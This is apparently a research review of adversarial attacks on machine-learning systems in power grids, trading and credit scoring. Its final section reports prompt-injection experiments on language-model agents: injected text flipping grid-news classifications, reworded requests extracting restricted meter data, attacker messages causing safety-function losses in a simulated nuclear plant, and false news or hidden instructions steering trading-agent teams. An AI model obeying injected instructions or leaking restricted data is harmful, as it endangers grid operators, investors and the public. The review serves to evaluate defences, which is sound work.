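Random tests miss this weakness because they seldom produce a harmful error at a moment when the grid is vulnerable. Suppose a grid is vulnerable at ten moments in a run, and at each of them an error in only one of its 36 readings could mislead the agent into causing a blackout. If a test corrupts one reading at every moment, picked at random each time, about three-quarters of runs will finish without a harmful error. An attacker who knows which reading to corrupt, and when, needs to do it only once. Random tests are useful for estimating how an agent copes with broken meters, but they show little about how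 it would cope with an attacker.

The comparison between the three methods was not entirely fair, because the learning attacker could change as many as three readings to zero or to very large numbers, while the calculated errors had to stay within 10%. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from the size of the changes rather than their timing. Ordinary bad-data detection might flag the learning attacker's crude changes if it checked the agent's inputs.

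The simulations also leave out safeguards that real grids have. Tjhay and colleagues envisage an assistant whose recommendations a human dispatcher can reject, but they tested the agent acting alone. Grid2Op does not model the staged load shedding that greatly reduced the damage in simulations of coordinated demand attacks. Pan and colleagues suggest that their 36-substation grid is approaching a realistic size, but the model of a North American regional grid used in the demand-attack simulations had more than 5,000 nodes. The experiments also give attackers generous access, often including unlimited practice against the agent or a good copy of it.

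### Explanations that also help an attacker

Operators may want to know why a model recommends an action before they take it. Many explanation tools rank the model's inputs by their influence on the output, but an attacker could use the same ranking to decide which inputs to change.

The restoration experiment gives an idea of how useful it is to know which inputs most influence a forecast, although Chao and colleagues used this information for a stress test rather than an explanation tool. They altered only the ten weather values with the most influence on each forecast. For one type of neural network, this raised the squared error 2.4 times as much as a standard attack that did not choose its inputs by influence. For another type, it raised the error 3.4 times as much.

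Defenders can use such rankings too. Tjhay and colleagues mapped the readings most likely to change their agent's decisions, and an operator could first protect the meters that produce them. Utilities could reasonably show explanations to control-room staff while withholding them from outsiders who can query the model.

### Adversarial training and other defences

In adversarial training, developers include attacks in a model's training so that it learns to cope with them. Pan and colleagues took an agent that had already learned to run the grid and trained it further against different opponents. The table shows how many of the 864 steps the agent then survived. These runs are separate from those described earlier.

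| Opponent during extra training | No attack | Random line cuts | Random cuts favouring busy lines | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Trained opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the strongest opponent helped in every test, including the one without an attack. Training against random cuts helped much less and may have made the agent more vulnerable to the trained opponent. Under attack, even the best agent suffered a blackout less than halfway through the three days. Pan and colleagues kept the opponent fixed while the agent improved, so their results do not show how the agent would do against an opponent trained to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

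The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports less encouraging results. An agent trained with an opponent did slightly better when that opponent was present but worse when it was absent. The agent's starting point may explain the difference, since Pan and colleagues found adversarial training difficult unless the agent had already learned to run the grid.

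Adversarial training of a forecasting model usually means adding altered weather or demand data to its training set. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) proposes it for demand forecasts. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasting in which adversarial training made models more robust but less accurate on normal data. A utility would get slightly worse forecasts on normal days in return for smaller errors during an attack. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how much reserve the grid already holds.

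*A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tackles poisoned demand records, which adversarial training against altered inputs does not address. It uses a form of regression that limits the influence of outliers. The simulated attacker raises or lowers a chosen share of past demand figures by a set percentage. The defence should work best when the false values are few and stand out from the rest, so it would probably do less against a backdoor whose training examples resemble real data.

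## Experiments on trading, credit and fraud-detection models

Most methods for fooling a learned model come from research on images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly without anyone noticing. Attackers have less freedom with financial inputs. An order to buy shares ties up money and may go through, the figures in a loan application have to agree with one another, and a fraudster cannot edit the bank's own records. Other traders may also react to an order, which changes the prices the model receives next. Experiments differ widely in how many of these limits they include, which heavily affects their results.

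### Orders that mislead a price forecast

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked models that forecast share prices from the order book. The models' input was the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. An attacker can change this average just by placing orders, even if nobody trades. For example, if traders offer to buy 900 shares at $9.99 and to sell 900 at $10.01, the average is $10.00. A new order to sell 200 shares at $10.01 raises it to $10.001.

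The experiment used Nasdaq records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether the average would be higher, lower or about the same ten seconds later.

In the strongest attack, the simulated attacker knew everything about the model and could see the whole minute in advance. The attack cut the accuracy of a neural network for Ford shares from 36.6% to 7.2%. The attacker's extra orders required about $24,000 of capital on average and made up 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. The attack lowered the accuracy of the same type of network for Nvidia shares by only 8 points. Attackers can add only whole shares, and Nvidia shares were too expensive for fine adjustments, at about $180 each compared with $9 for Ford.

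Since no real attacker can see the future, Goldblum and colleagues also prepared a fixed sequence of orders that could work at any time. They designed it against one neural network and tested it on that network and other models, counting only cases that each model had got right before the attack. It produced the attacker's chosen prediction in 36% of cases on the original network, 40% on a different type of network and 12% on a linear model.

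These figures are hard to convert into a financial loss. Without an attack, the models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues note that even profitable models often beat guessing by only a few points, but they did not test whether theirs made money. They put the attacker's average cost below $1. That average excludes fees and lets gains cancel losses, so it is a poor guide to the risk of holding $24,000 of shares while the price falls. The simulation also replayed historical records, so other traders could not respond to the extra orders.

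The orders resembled spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofing is illegal in the United States, so an attacker would have to avoid market surveillance as well as limit trading costs. Trading firms can use the same method to test a model before deployment. The results also give them some reason to consider simpler models, because linear models were usually a little less accurate but harder to fool than the network used to design the attack.

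### False prices in a data feed

An attacker who controls a data feed can attack trading programs without making any trades. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues considered a dishonest or hacked broker that adds tiny errors to the prices it sends to these programs. They tested three neural networks on one-minute prices of large US companies from late 2017 and early 2018. The networks normally predicted the direction of the price over the next five minutes with about 67% accuracy.

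The false prices differed from the real ones by about 0.02%, or 27 cents on a share worth $1,100. The attack changed 40% to 44% of the networks' predictions, compared with 16% to 18% for random errors of the same size. Under attack, the networks predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average, but this is a less fair measure because half of the test cases were real rises and the networks would often have predicted a rise anyway.

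An attack designed against one network succeeded 93% to 95% of the time on the other two. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because the same code prepared the data for all three networks. Firms that build on the same open-source trading program could also share a weakness, which would be a common-mode failure. Independently developed programs might have less in common.

Most defences did poorly even though the researchers let the defender know the exact alteration. One detector missed the false prices and another raised many false alarms. Retraining the networks on altered examples reduced the attack's success from over 90% to about 70%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal data from almost 70% to just under 60%. Comparing prices from several brokers looks more promising, because an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. But extra feeds cost money, and delays sometimes make uncorrupted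 feeds disagree. A regulator could still compare the feeds afterwards, when speed matters less.

Later experiments have applied similar attacks to other financial models. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) used full access to a model to double the slope of its 20-day share-price forecast. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) found that modest changes to simulated prices significantly increased the losses of a neural network that trades to offset a firm's risks. Neither experiment measured effects on a market.

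### Attacks in a market that responds

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, used ABIDES, a simulator in which many programs trade with one another and each order can move the price. Their attacker had a fixed budget and could influence its victim only by trading. It cut the profits of three reinforcement-learning traders by 139%, 94% and 86%, so the first lost money. The third was developed by a company and normally outperformed the other two.

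This is better evidence than a replay of old data, because prices responded and the attacker had to pay for its trades. But the attacker had information an ordinary trader would lack. It saw each decision the victim made, and its training score depended on the probabilities the victim assigned to possible actions. Ataiefard and Hemmati write that many platforms make traders' actions public. However, an order book does not normally show who placed each order, and keeping orders anonymous should make this attack harder.

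A firm that watches the wrong performance measure may not notice an attack. Piazza and colleagues tested attacks on programs that trade Bitcoin, according to the survey by Zeng and colleagues. The attacks reduced the programs' wealth, but often without a matching change in the total reward the programs had learned to maximise.

Adversarial training has worked better for market makers than for the price-prediction networks. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Spooner and Savani trained a simulated market maker against an opponent that chose unfavourable market conditions. The market maker learned to avoid risk and outperformed conventionally trained ones whether or not the opponent was present. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) extends the method to a market in which trades move the price and each order makes further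 orders more likely.

### Loan and payment records that must stay valid

A lender can reject an impossible application before its model scores it. For example, the terms of a loan determine the monthly payment:

payment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

L is the loan amount, r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly payment of $332. If an attack lowers the payment field to $300 and changes nothing else, recalculating the payment from L, r and t reveals the change.

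*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that ignore such rules with attacks that obey them. The table gives results for neural networks trained on public data, including loans from the US company Lending Club. It shows the average number of predictions that changed on valid records and, in brackets, their share of all changed predictions.

| Data | Attack ignores the rules | Attack repairs the record at each step | Attack also leaves locked fields alone |
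|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 (0.1%) | 2,071 (73%) | 2,832 (100%) |
| Online payments | 0 (0%) | 94 (47%) | 4.3 (100%) |
| Simulated card payments | 0 (0%) | 17 (100%) | 13 (100%) |

Locked fields are those an attacker could not change, such as credit-bureau records. Across the whole test set of about 26,800 loans, the attack's success rate was 0.01% when it ignored the rules for valid records and 11% when it followed them and left the locked fields unchanged. A lender that tested its model with the first kind of attack and discarded the invalid records would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. For online payments, locking fields cut the success rate from about 0.8% to 0.04%, because the model relied mostly on information the attacker could not control.

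The loan figures probably overstate what a dishonest borrower could gain, because a changed prediction can also mean that the model now rejects a good borrower. Borrowers could also change the amount and length of the loan. Someone who asks for less money may really be a safer borrower, so the new prediction is not always a mistake.

Locking fields offered more protection in Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues' *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which used about 396,000 Lending Club loans. The study scored models by the chance that they rank a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one, so guessing scores 0.5. The normal score was 0.90. Attacks that could change any field lowered it to 0.74–0.78, but attacks limited to fields such as income, existing debts and the purpose of the loan lowered it only to 0.86–0.88. One of the limited attacks made a standard scoring model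 flag 7% fewer applicants as likely to default.

Niewzwaag and colleagues did not let the attacker change the amount or length of the loan, which may explain part of the difference from FraudBench. Their limited attack may still have allowed unrealistically large changes, because it could move a field by up to a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data went up to $8.7 million, though the researchers removed some extreme values. An applicant could misstate their income by much less if the lender checked payslips.

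Some fraud-detection experiments don't show whether their attacks are possible in practice. Zeng and colleagues' survey describes one by Foka and colleagues in which altering card payments reduced the share of frauds that a model caught from 92% to 56%. The changes also worked well against a different type of model. But the fields in that dataset are anonymous mathematical combinations of the originals, so nobody can check whether a real payment could produce the altered values. Fursov and colleagues (2021) made a more realistic change, altering one or two transactions in a customer's history. According to the survey, this changed the model's output more than 80% of the time, even when the attacker did not know how the model worked.

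### How well the defences worked on credit and fraud data

In FraudBench, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural networks on the three datasets with realistic rules. On the loan data, the attack lowered the network's score from 0.31 to 0.11 (guessing scores about 0.20), and adversarial training restored it to 0.32. Limiting unusually high or low values did not help on any of the three datasets. Combining several models worked well on a fourth dataset, which had no such rules, but very poorly on the online and simulated card payments.

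Niewzwaag and colleagues report even larger gains, but these call for caution. After adversarial training, their models scored 0.95 to 0.98 against the attacks they had trained on, higher than the 0.90 they had scored on honest applications. A defence should not make false applications easier to judge than honest ones. The simulated attack may have left different traces on good and bad borrowers' applications, and the models may have learned to recognise these traces, which real applicants might not leave. The training also helped much less against random corruption of the data.

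### Poisoned labels and backdoors

In an experiment by Kure and colleagues (2025), swapping 5% of the honest and fraudulent labels on past insurance claims cut the share of frauds a model caught from 88% to 47%, according to the survey by Zeng and colleagues. So few swaps can do this much damage because frauds are rare. If 1,000 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, swapping labels between 250 frauds and 250 honest claims changes only 5% of the labels but marks a quarter of the frauds as honest.

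A firm could catch a drop this large by testing each new version on a fixed set of cases that investigators have carefully checked. Slow poisoning is harder to notice. In another experiment in the survey, Zhan and colleagues (2024) added a few bad examples each time a model was retrained on artificial data. The model's error rate was below 1% after ten rounds but reached 30% after fifteen. A firm that compares each new version only with the previous one could miss the early stages, so it should also compare each new version with a much older one.

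Backdoors can enter when several firms train a credit model together without sharing their raw data. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which a participant planted a backdoor without seeing which borrowers had defaulted. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time on Lending Club and other loan data, while the model's normal performance held up. Lenders can reduce the risk by vetting participants and testing whether unusual values from any one of them can reverse a decision.

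### From one firm's loss to harm to a market

Most of these experiments measure a wrong prediction or one firm's loss. The effect on a market depends largely on how much the affected firms trade. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give the formula for the square-root law that Kohli's simulations also used:

price change = daily volatility × Y × √(order size / daily volume)

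In real markets, a trade moves a share's price by about half the share's daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the trade's fraction of the day's volume. If daily volatility is 2% and a fooled trading program buys 1% of the day's volume, the price rises by about 0.1%. Buying a quarter of the day's volume would raise it by only about 0.5%. Serious harm would therefore probably require many firms to make the same mistake, or other traders to amplify it, as in a fire sale. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that false prices could start such a cascade, but they did not test this.

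The simulations that measure effects on a market mostly study programs that themselves manipulate prices. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program in ABIDES whose only goal was to maximise profit and which discovered spoofing. It also summarises research in which spoofing made simulated prices less informative and more volatile. Detection can limit the damage. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a study by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing program learned to evade increasingly good detectors, but its orders became less effective at moving the price.

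How easily a program learns to manipulate prices also depends on how the simulated market responds to trades. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) found that a program learned profitable manipulation in a market where trades moved prices permanently but not in proportion to their size. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) found repeated cycles of manipulation when one learning program traded among investors who followed the crowd, but only when price impact grew with the square root of trade size. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) used real cryptocurrency order books to estimate how an extra order would shift the expected price. These estimates come from past patterns, so they may not hold once someone places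 the order.

Even the newest simulators respond differently from real markets. Nigmatulin and colleagues used data for five Nasdaq stocks to test five neural networks that generate new orders. Large orders did move the simulated prices, but the effect grew too quickly with order size. An order four times as large moved the price about 2.4 to 5.4 times as far, compared with twice as far under the square-root law. In real markets, the price also reverses about half of its move after a large order ends, but none of the networks reproduced this. An attack tested in such a simulator could therefore appear more profitable, and its damage longer-lasting, than in a real market.

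## Experiments on language-model agents in control rooms and trading

Unlike a fraud model, which takes a fixed list of fields, a language-model agent reads free text, much of it written by people its operator does not control. The agent may also act on what it reads, by running a grid study or placing an order. Researchers have tested such agents in simulated control rooms and trading firms. Most of these experiments measure how often false or malicious text changes a decision, and fewer measure how much harm the changed decisions cause.

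### How the agents work and what outsiders can change

An agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a task from its user, then works in a loop. It chooses a tool, sends it a request, adds the result to everything it has read so far, and chooses the next step. A grid agent might read a network model and a list of alarms, call a program that calculates power flows, and recommend moving power off a busy line. A trading agent might read prices, company accounts and news, call a program that calculates risk, and recommend a trade or send the order itself.

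| Input | In a control room | In trading | Who could influence it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | News and customers' reports of outages | News and social-media posts | Anyone who can publish |
| Documents from other organisations | Suppliers' notices, regulators' letters | Company filings, brokers' research | Someone who impersonates or breaks into the sender |
| Measurements and prices | Meter readings, weather data | Share prices, order books | Someone with access to the data feed or, for prices, enough money to trade |
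| Other agents' output | Advice from a maintenance assistant | A report from an analyst agent | Anyone who can mislead the other agent |

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to the fact that language models process instructions, documents and tool results as one sequence of text, whereas a conventional program can keep commands and data apart. Labels show where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently, so it can mistake a sentence in a news article for an instruction from the user.

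A false statement can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. If an agent sells shares because it read a made-up report of a fraud investigation, it is doing what its user wanted, but based on wrong information. This is false data injection through text, and a filter that searches for hidden instructions will miss it.

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection, and none combined strong security with speed and usefulness. Text filters were cheap to run but missed more sophisticated attacks. Restricting what the agent could do gave better protection, but some of these systems cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent could not finish complex tasks. Many defences had looked better in older tests because they made the agent ignore outside text, which it did not need for those tests. Ignoring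 outside text is a poor solution in a control room or on a trading desk, where the agent is supposed to change its advice when an alarm or a news report arrives.

### Early tests on grid text

*Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2024) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 sorted 423 short news messages by whether they reported an incident at a renewable-energy site. The models were right 89% to 94% of the time. The simulated attacker could add text to a message but could not see the model's answer.

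When the added text told the models to answer "no", all five missed every incident. Their accuracy was still 52% because 52% of the messages reported no incident. When the text told them to answer "yes", four models answered "yes" to nearly every message, while Gemini 2.0 still rejected about a fifth of the irrelevant ones.

Li and colleagues also gave the models data about electricity meters and told them to reveal only summaries. All five refused a direct request for the data in 100 out of 100 tests, but revealed everything in all 100 when the researchers reworded the request. The researchers did not test a defence, but a utility could avoid this leak by never giving the model data that its user is not allowed to see. Newer models have replaced all five, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest.

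### A benchmark for grid studies

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an agent can carry out an engineering study and support its conclusions with calculations. In the pilot, the agent must find which pairs of line failures would cause the worst overloads on a standard 39-node grid. The grid's 46 lines form 1,035 pairs, but the agent may run an exact check on only 80. It can use two rough rankings to choose which pairs to check, and it can also change generators' output to reduce the overloads. The agent then reports 20 pairs, and a hidden program that has calculated all 1,035 scores the report.

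The main score counts a pair only if it is among the true worst 20 and the agent both checked and reported it:

evidence-backed recall = (worst-20 pairs checked and reported) / 20

| Method | Evidence-backed recall |
|---|---|
| Script that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random checks | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the language models but worse than a simple rule of thumb, and its score varied widely across the eight versions of the grid. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of eight runs. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although a script with the same tools cut them by about 8%.

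The benchmark also defines a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous pairs missing from the evidence-backed report. The pilot classes 52 pairs as dangerous but limits the report to 20, so even a perfect report would have a false-safe rate of 62%. The rate cannot show whether an agent is safe unless the report can include more pairs.

PowerAgentBench-SS does not test whether an agent would notice corrupted evidence. The agent's data and tool results come from the same grid model that is used to compute the hidden score, so they are always true within the test. In a real attack, false readings might make a heavily loaded line look half empty. An agent could then check every pair correctly, cite a calculation for every claim and still call a dangerous failure safe. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found that a safety check gives little protection against false telemetry if it relies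 on the same telemetry as the agent.

### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sends them messages. The five agents are a senior operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, and the attack succeeds as soon as the plant loses any one of them, so nobody has to judge whether an agent's words were harmful.

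The attacker cannot operate the controls directly but can send up to ten messages, and sees a short summary of the effect after each one. The messages arrive through four channels, which represent an outsider, someone posing as staff, a compromised supplier and a compromised assistant agent. A fixed program decides how serious each proposed action is, and a rule-based stand-in for a human supervisor must approve the serious ones.

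Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, with one model playing all five roles in each session. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.5 in 11.4% each, and Gemma 4 in 12.1%. Fifty attacks defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. The researchers infer that the models have different weaknesses, and that a panel of all four could in principle have stopped every attack if every action had required all four to approve it.

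Independent failures could explain the lack of overlap. If the four models failed independently at these rates, about 55 attacks would defeat at least one model, and it would be very unlikely for any attack to defeat all four. Each model faced each attack only once, so the same model might have failed on different attacks in a second run. A panel of models would still be useful if their failures were independent, but an attacker could adapt to it, and requiring unanimous approval might delay an urgent action. It is also unclear how many of the losses the attacks caused, because the plant was already leaking coolant at the start of 94 of the 149 sessions, and the main results include no comparison without an attacker.

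#### Guardrails and a safety adviser

In a separate experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each model instead of replaying old ones. GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Both rates are well above those in the replay test, where GPT-5.4 mini did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's score against a fixed set of attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

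The researchers also switched two defences on and off. One was a set of ten guardrails, including checks on senders, limits on message rates and a requirement to cite procedures. The other was the safety adviser, which could object but not veto. The table shows the share of sessions that ended in a lost safety function when the plant started in normal operation. Each figure is based on 72 sessions.

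| Defences | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Adviser only | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails only | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

Together, the defences stopped almost every attack on GPT-5.4 mini but did not help Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few sessions, the increase to 43.1% could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence that the defences did harm. The adviser ran on the same model as the operators. Among requests from people falsely claiming authority, the Claude adviser approved many that the GPT adviser opposed. This may be a common-mode failure, in which the adviser makes the same mistake as the operators it is supposed to check.

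Even for GPT-5.4 mini, the benefit disappeared when the plant started with a coolant leak. The plant then lost a safety function in 29.2% of sessions with both defences and 23.6% with neither. An operator would therefore have to test the defences with its own model, under both normal and emergency conditions. The simulator describes the plant in text and does not model reactor physics, so these figures are not estimates of real accident rates.

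### Three experiments on trading agents

Many trading agents copy the structure of an investment firm. Analyst agents read prices, news and social media, researcher agents argue for and against buying, a trader agent proposes an order, and a risk manager agent approves or changes it. If one analyst reads something false, the other agents might correct or outvote that analyst, but they might also repeat the false information and make it look better supported. Trading agents already manage real money, and some have lost six-figure sums, so it matters whether a team corrects false information or spreads it.

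*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) followed false social-media posts through teams of agents with several different designs. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on different members of a team and compared ways of reaching a decision. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated hundreds of agents trading the same share.

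| | Sua and colleagues | Na and colleagues | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1, Qwen3 235B | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Market | Apple shares, November 2021 | Bitcoin, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, January to March 2026 | One simulated share for one hour |
| Where the attack enters | Social-media posts | News, social-media posts or an agent's own input or instructions | A news headline |
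| Baselines | No attack; a single agent | No attack; a single agent; buying and holding | The same market without agents |
| Prices react to the agents' trades | No | No | Yes |

### A team compared with a single agent

The basic team in Sua and colleagues' experiment had three analysts, one each for social media, news and company accounts, and a coordinator who combined their views. The attacker's false posts were all negative and made up 15% to 75% of the posts the social-media analyst read. The table shows how many percentage points of return each design lost over the month, compared with the same design without an attack. The ranges cover the results across those shares of false posts.

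| Design | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 5.2 to 6.2 | 4.5 to 5.2 |
| Basic team | 0.6 to 4.4 | 1.5 to 6.1 |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | 0.3 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| One coordinator looks for good news, another for bad | 0.1 to 1.3 | From a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.9 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping sources | From a gain of 0.1 to a loss of 1.1 | From a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 0.8 |

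With GPT-4o mini, the basic team reduced the attack's effect. Its coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far as the social-media analyst's, because the other two analysts still had accurate information. But with Qwen2.5, the basic team lost more than the single agent once false posts made up at least 60% of the total, so adding analysts was not enough. The last two designs, intended as defences, worked much better because they made the system compare conflicting evidence before deciding.

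These results cover only Apple's shares in one month of 2021. False pessimism costs an investor money when the price rises, but could be harmless or even profitable when it falls. The models might also have remembered how the shares performed, since that month was before their training ended. The experiment does not test filters that might remove the false posts before they reach the analyst. Sua and colleagues also report the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, but it is unreliable over such a short time. For TradingAgents, a popular published design, the ratio improved by 7.8 under an attack that lowered the return by 2.1 percentage points.

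Na and colleagues also found that teams resisted attacks better than a single agent. They counted an attack as successful if it produced the attacker's chosen decision on a day when the system would otherwise have decided differently. Attacks that aimed to make GPT-4.1 buy succeeded 70% of the time against a single agent and 29% to 48% against teams. For Qwen3, the figures were 88% and 60% to 82%. The comparison somewhat favours teams because one of the three attacks changes an agent's instructions, which gives the attacker control of an entire single-agent system but only one of the three analysts in a team.

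### Voting and the final decision

A majority vote protects a team only if the honest members disagree with the attacker. If an attacker controls one of three analysts and wants the team to buy, the attacker loses when both honest analysts say "hold" but wins when either already says "buy". In Na and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying on about 45% of the days that counted.

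The table shows how often each attack on one analyst succeeded with GPT-4.1, both in a team that votes and in one where a single agent reads the three analysts' reports and decides.

| Attack | Aim: sell, team votes | Aim: sell, one agent decides | Aim: buy, team votes | Aim: buy, one agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 0.7% | 5.6% | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| Instructions hidden in posts | 1.6% | 21.0% | 51.2% | 33.2% |
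| Changed goal for the analyst | 0.3% | 55.7% | 9.5% | 61.6% |

Voting worked very well against false reasons to sell, because the honest analysts rarely voted to sell, but poorly against false news and hidden instructions that favoured buying. When the attacker reached two analysts this way, the attack success rate rose to 69%.

Qwen3 showed no such clear pattern. In one setup, analysts revised their reports after reading one another's, and false news made the team sell in 29% of cases. The rate was 17% when analysts reported directly to one deciding agent. Sharing reports seems to have spread the false signal, perhaps because other analysts adopted it when they revised their own.

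The outcome also depends on which agent makes the final decision. In a longer chain of GPT-4.1 agents, false news articles succeeded 19% to 22% of the time and instructions in social-media posts 24% to 30%. An attack on the risk manager, which made the final decision, succeeded 96% to 99% of the time. A team's earlier discussion therefore offers no protection if someone compromises its last member. Risk managers aren't necessarily easier to fool than analysts, though, because this attacker could alter the risk manager's input directly. Na and colleagues recommend adding a further independent check, verifying where information comes from and auditing agents' instructions, but they tested none of these measures.

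A successful attack on the risk manager typically left the final value of a $100,000 portfolio unchanged, because an order to sell has no effect on a portfolio that holds no shares. Repeated attacks cost more. Without an attack, the voting team with GPT-4.1 earned 12.3 percentage points more over the quarter than buying and holding the same assets would have. False news or hidden instructions meant to make it buy removed almost all of that advantage. The team with one deciding agent started with a smaller advantage, 5.4 points, but kept 1.4 points under false news and 3.9 under hidden instructions. These figures leave out trading costs and cover only five heavily covered assets. Success rates also varied by about four percentage points between runs of the same test, so small differences between designs mean little.

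### Many agents that read the same headline

A false signal can also spread between agents that never communicate, as in a fire sale. Wang and Saxena first gave three models 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case and GPT-5.6 Luna in 77%, nearly always the whole holding. Adding analysts' summaries and a risk manager's advice to the prompt, to imitate a team, made little difference. Each decision still came from one model reading one prompt, so this result does not contradict the evidence that an actual team of agents can dampen a false signal.

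The models' caution about old hoaxes may come partly from memory. When Gemini was given a false report of explosions at the White House that hackers had posted in 2013, it sold in 28% of cases and often recognised the incident. After the researchers replaced the president's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Testing a model on famous hoaxes could therefore make it look safer than it would be against a new hoax.

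The researchers then simulated a market for a share worth $100. Value traders in this market buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price should settle about $2.50 lower, where value traders buy shares as fast as the program sells them (80 × 2.5 = 200). In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%.

Four hundred agents own the same number of shares, but each makes a new decision every four minutes. Nearly all of them sell within four minutes of the false headline, at almost 500 shares a second. By the same calculation, the price should fall by about $6. The average fall was 9.6%, probably because some sales coincided and each sale moved the price further as the market became less stable. The price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with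 300.

DeepSeek agents also made other falls worse, because they often sold when they had already lost money and the price was dropping. Four hundred of them turned the 2.6% fall into a 6.7% fall without any false news. GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so it left that fall unchanged.

False news did far less harm in Kohli's simulation of AI-managed savings, where agents spread their money over 20 large shares, than in this one, where agents sell their entire holding in a single thinly traded share. The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on their timing. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs and 600 in 97%. Crashing a market ten times as deep took roughly ten times as many agents.

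### Controls that stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena tested controls outside the language model. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, after the false headline and in a crash that a large outside seller started.

| Control | False headline | Crash started by an outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pauses trading after a large price move | 8.2% | 12.9% |
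| Agents wait for a second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after losing 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Second source, loss limit and freeze together | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Waiting for a second source keeps agents from acting on a false headline, but it doesn't stop agents from reacting to prices. It also fails if another outlet copies the false report. When this check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still ended in a crash.

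The exchange's pause never started after the headline because it compared the price with the average price over the previous five minutes, and the agents' sales lowered that average too. The automatic freeze reacted sooner because it checked for a sharp fall within one minute. It also stopped trading unnecessarily, on average 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

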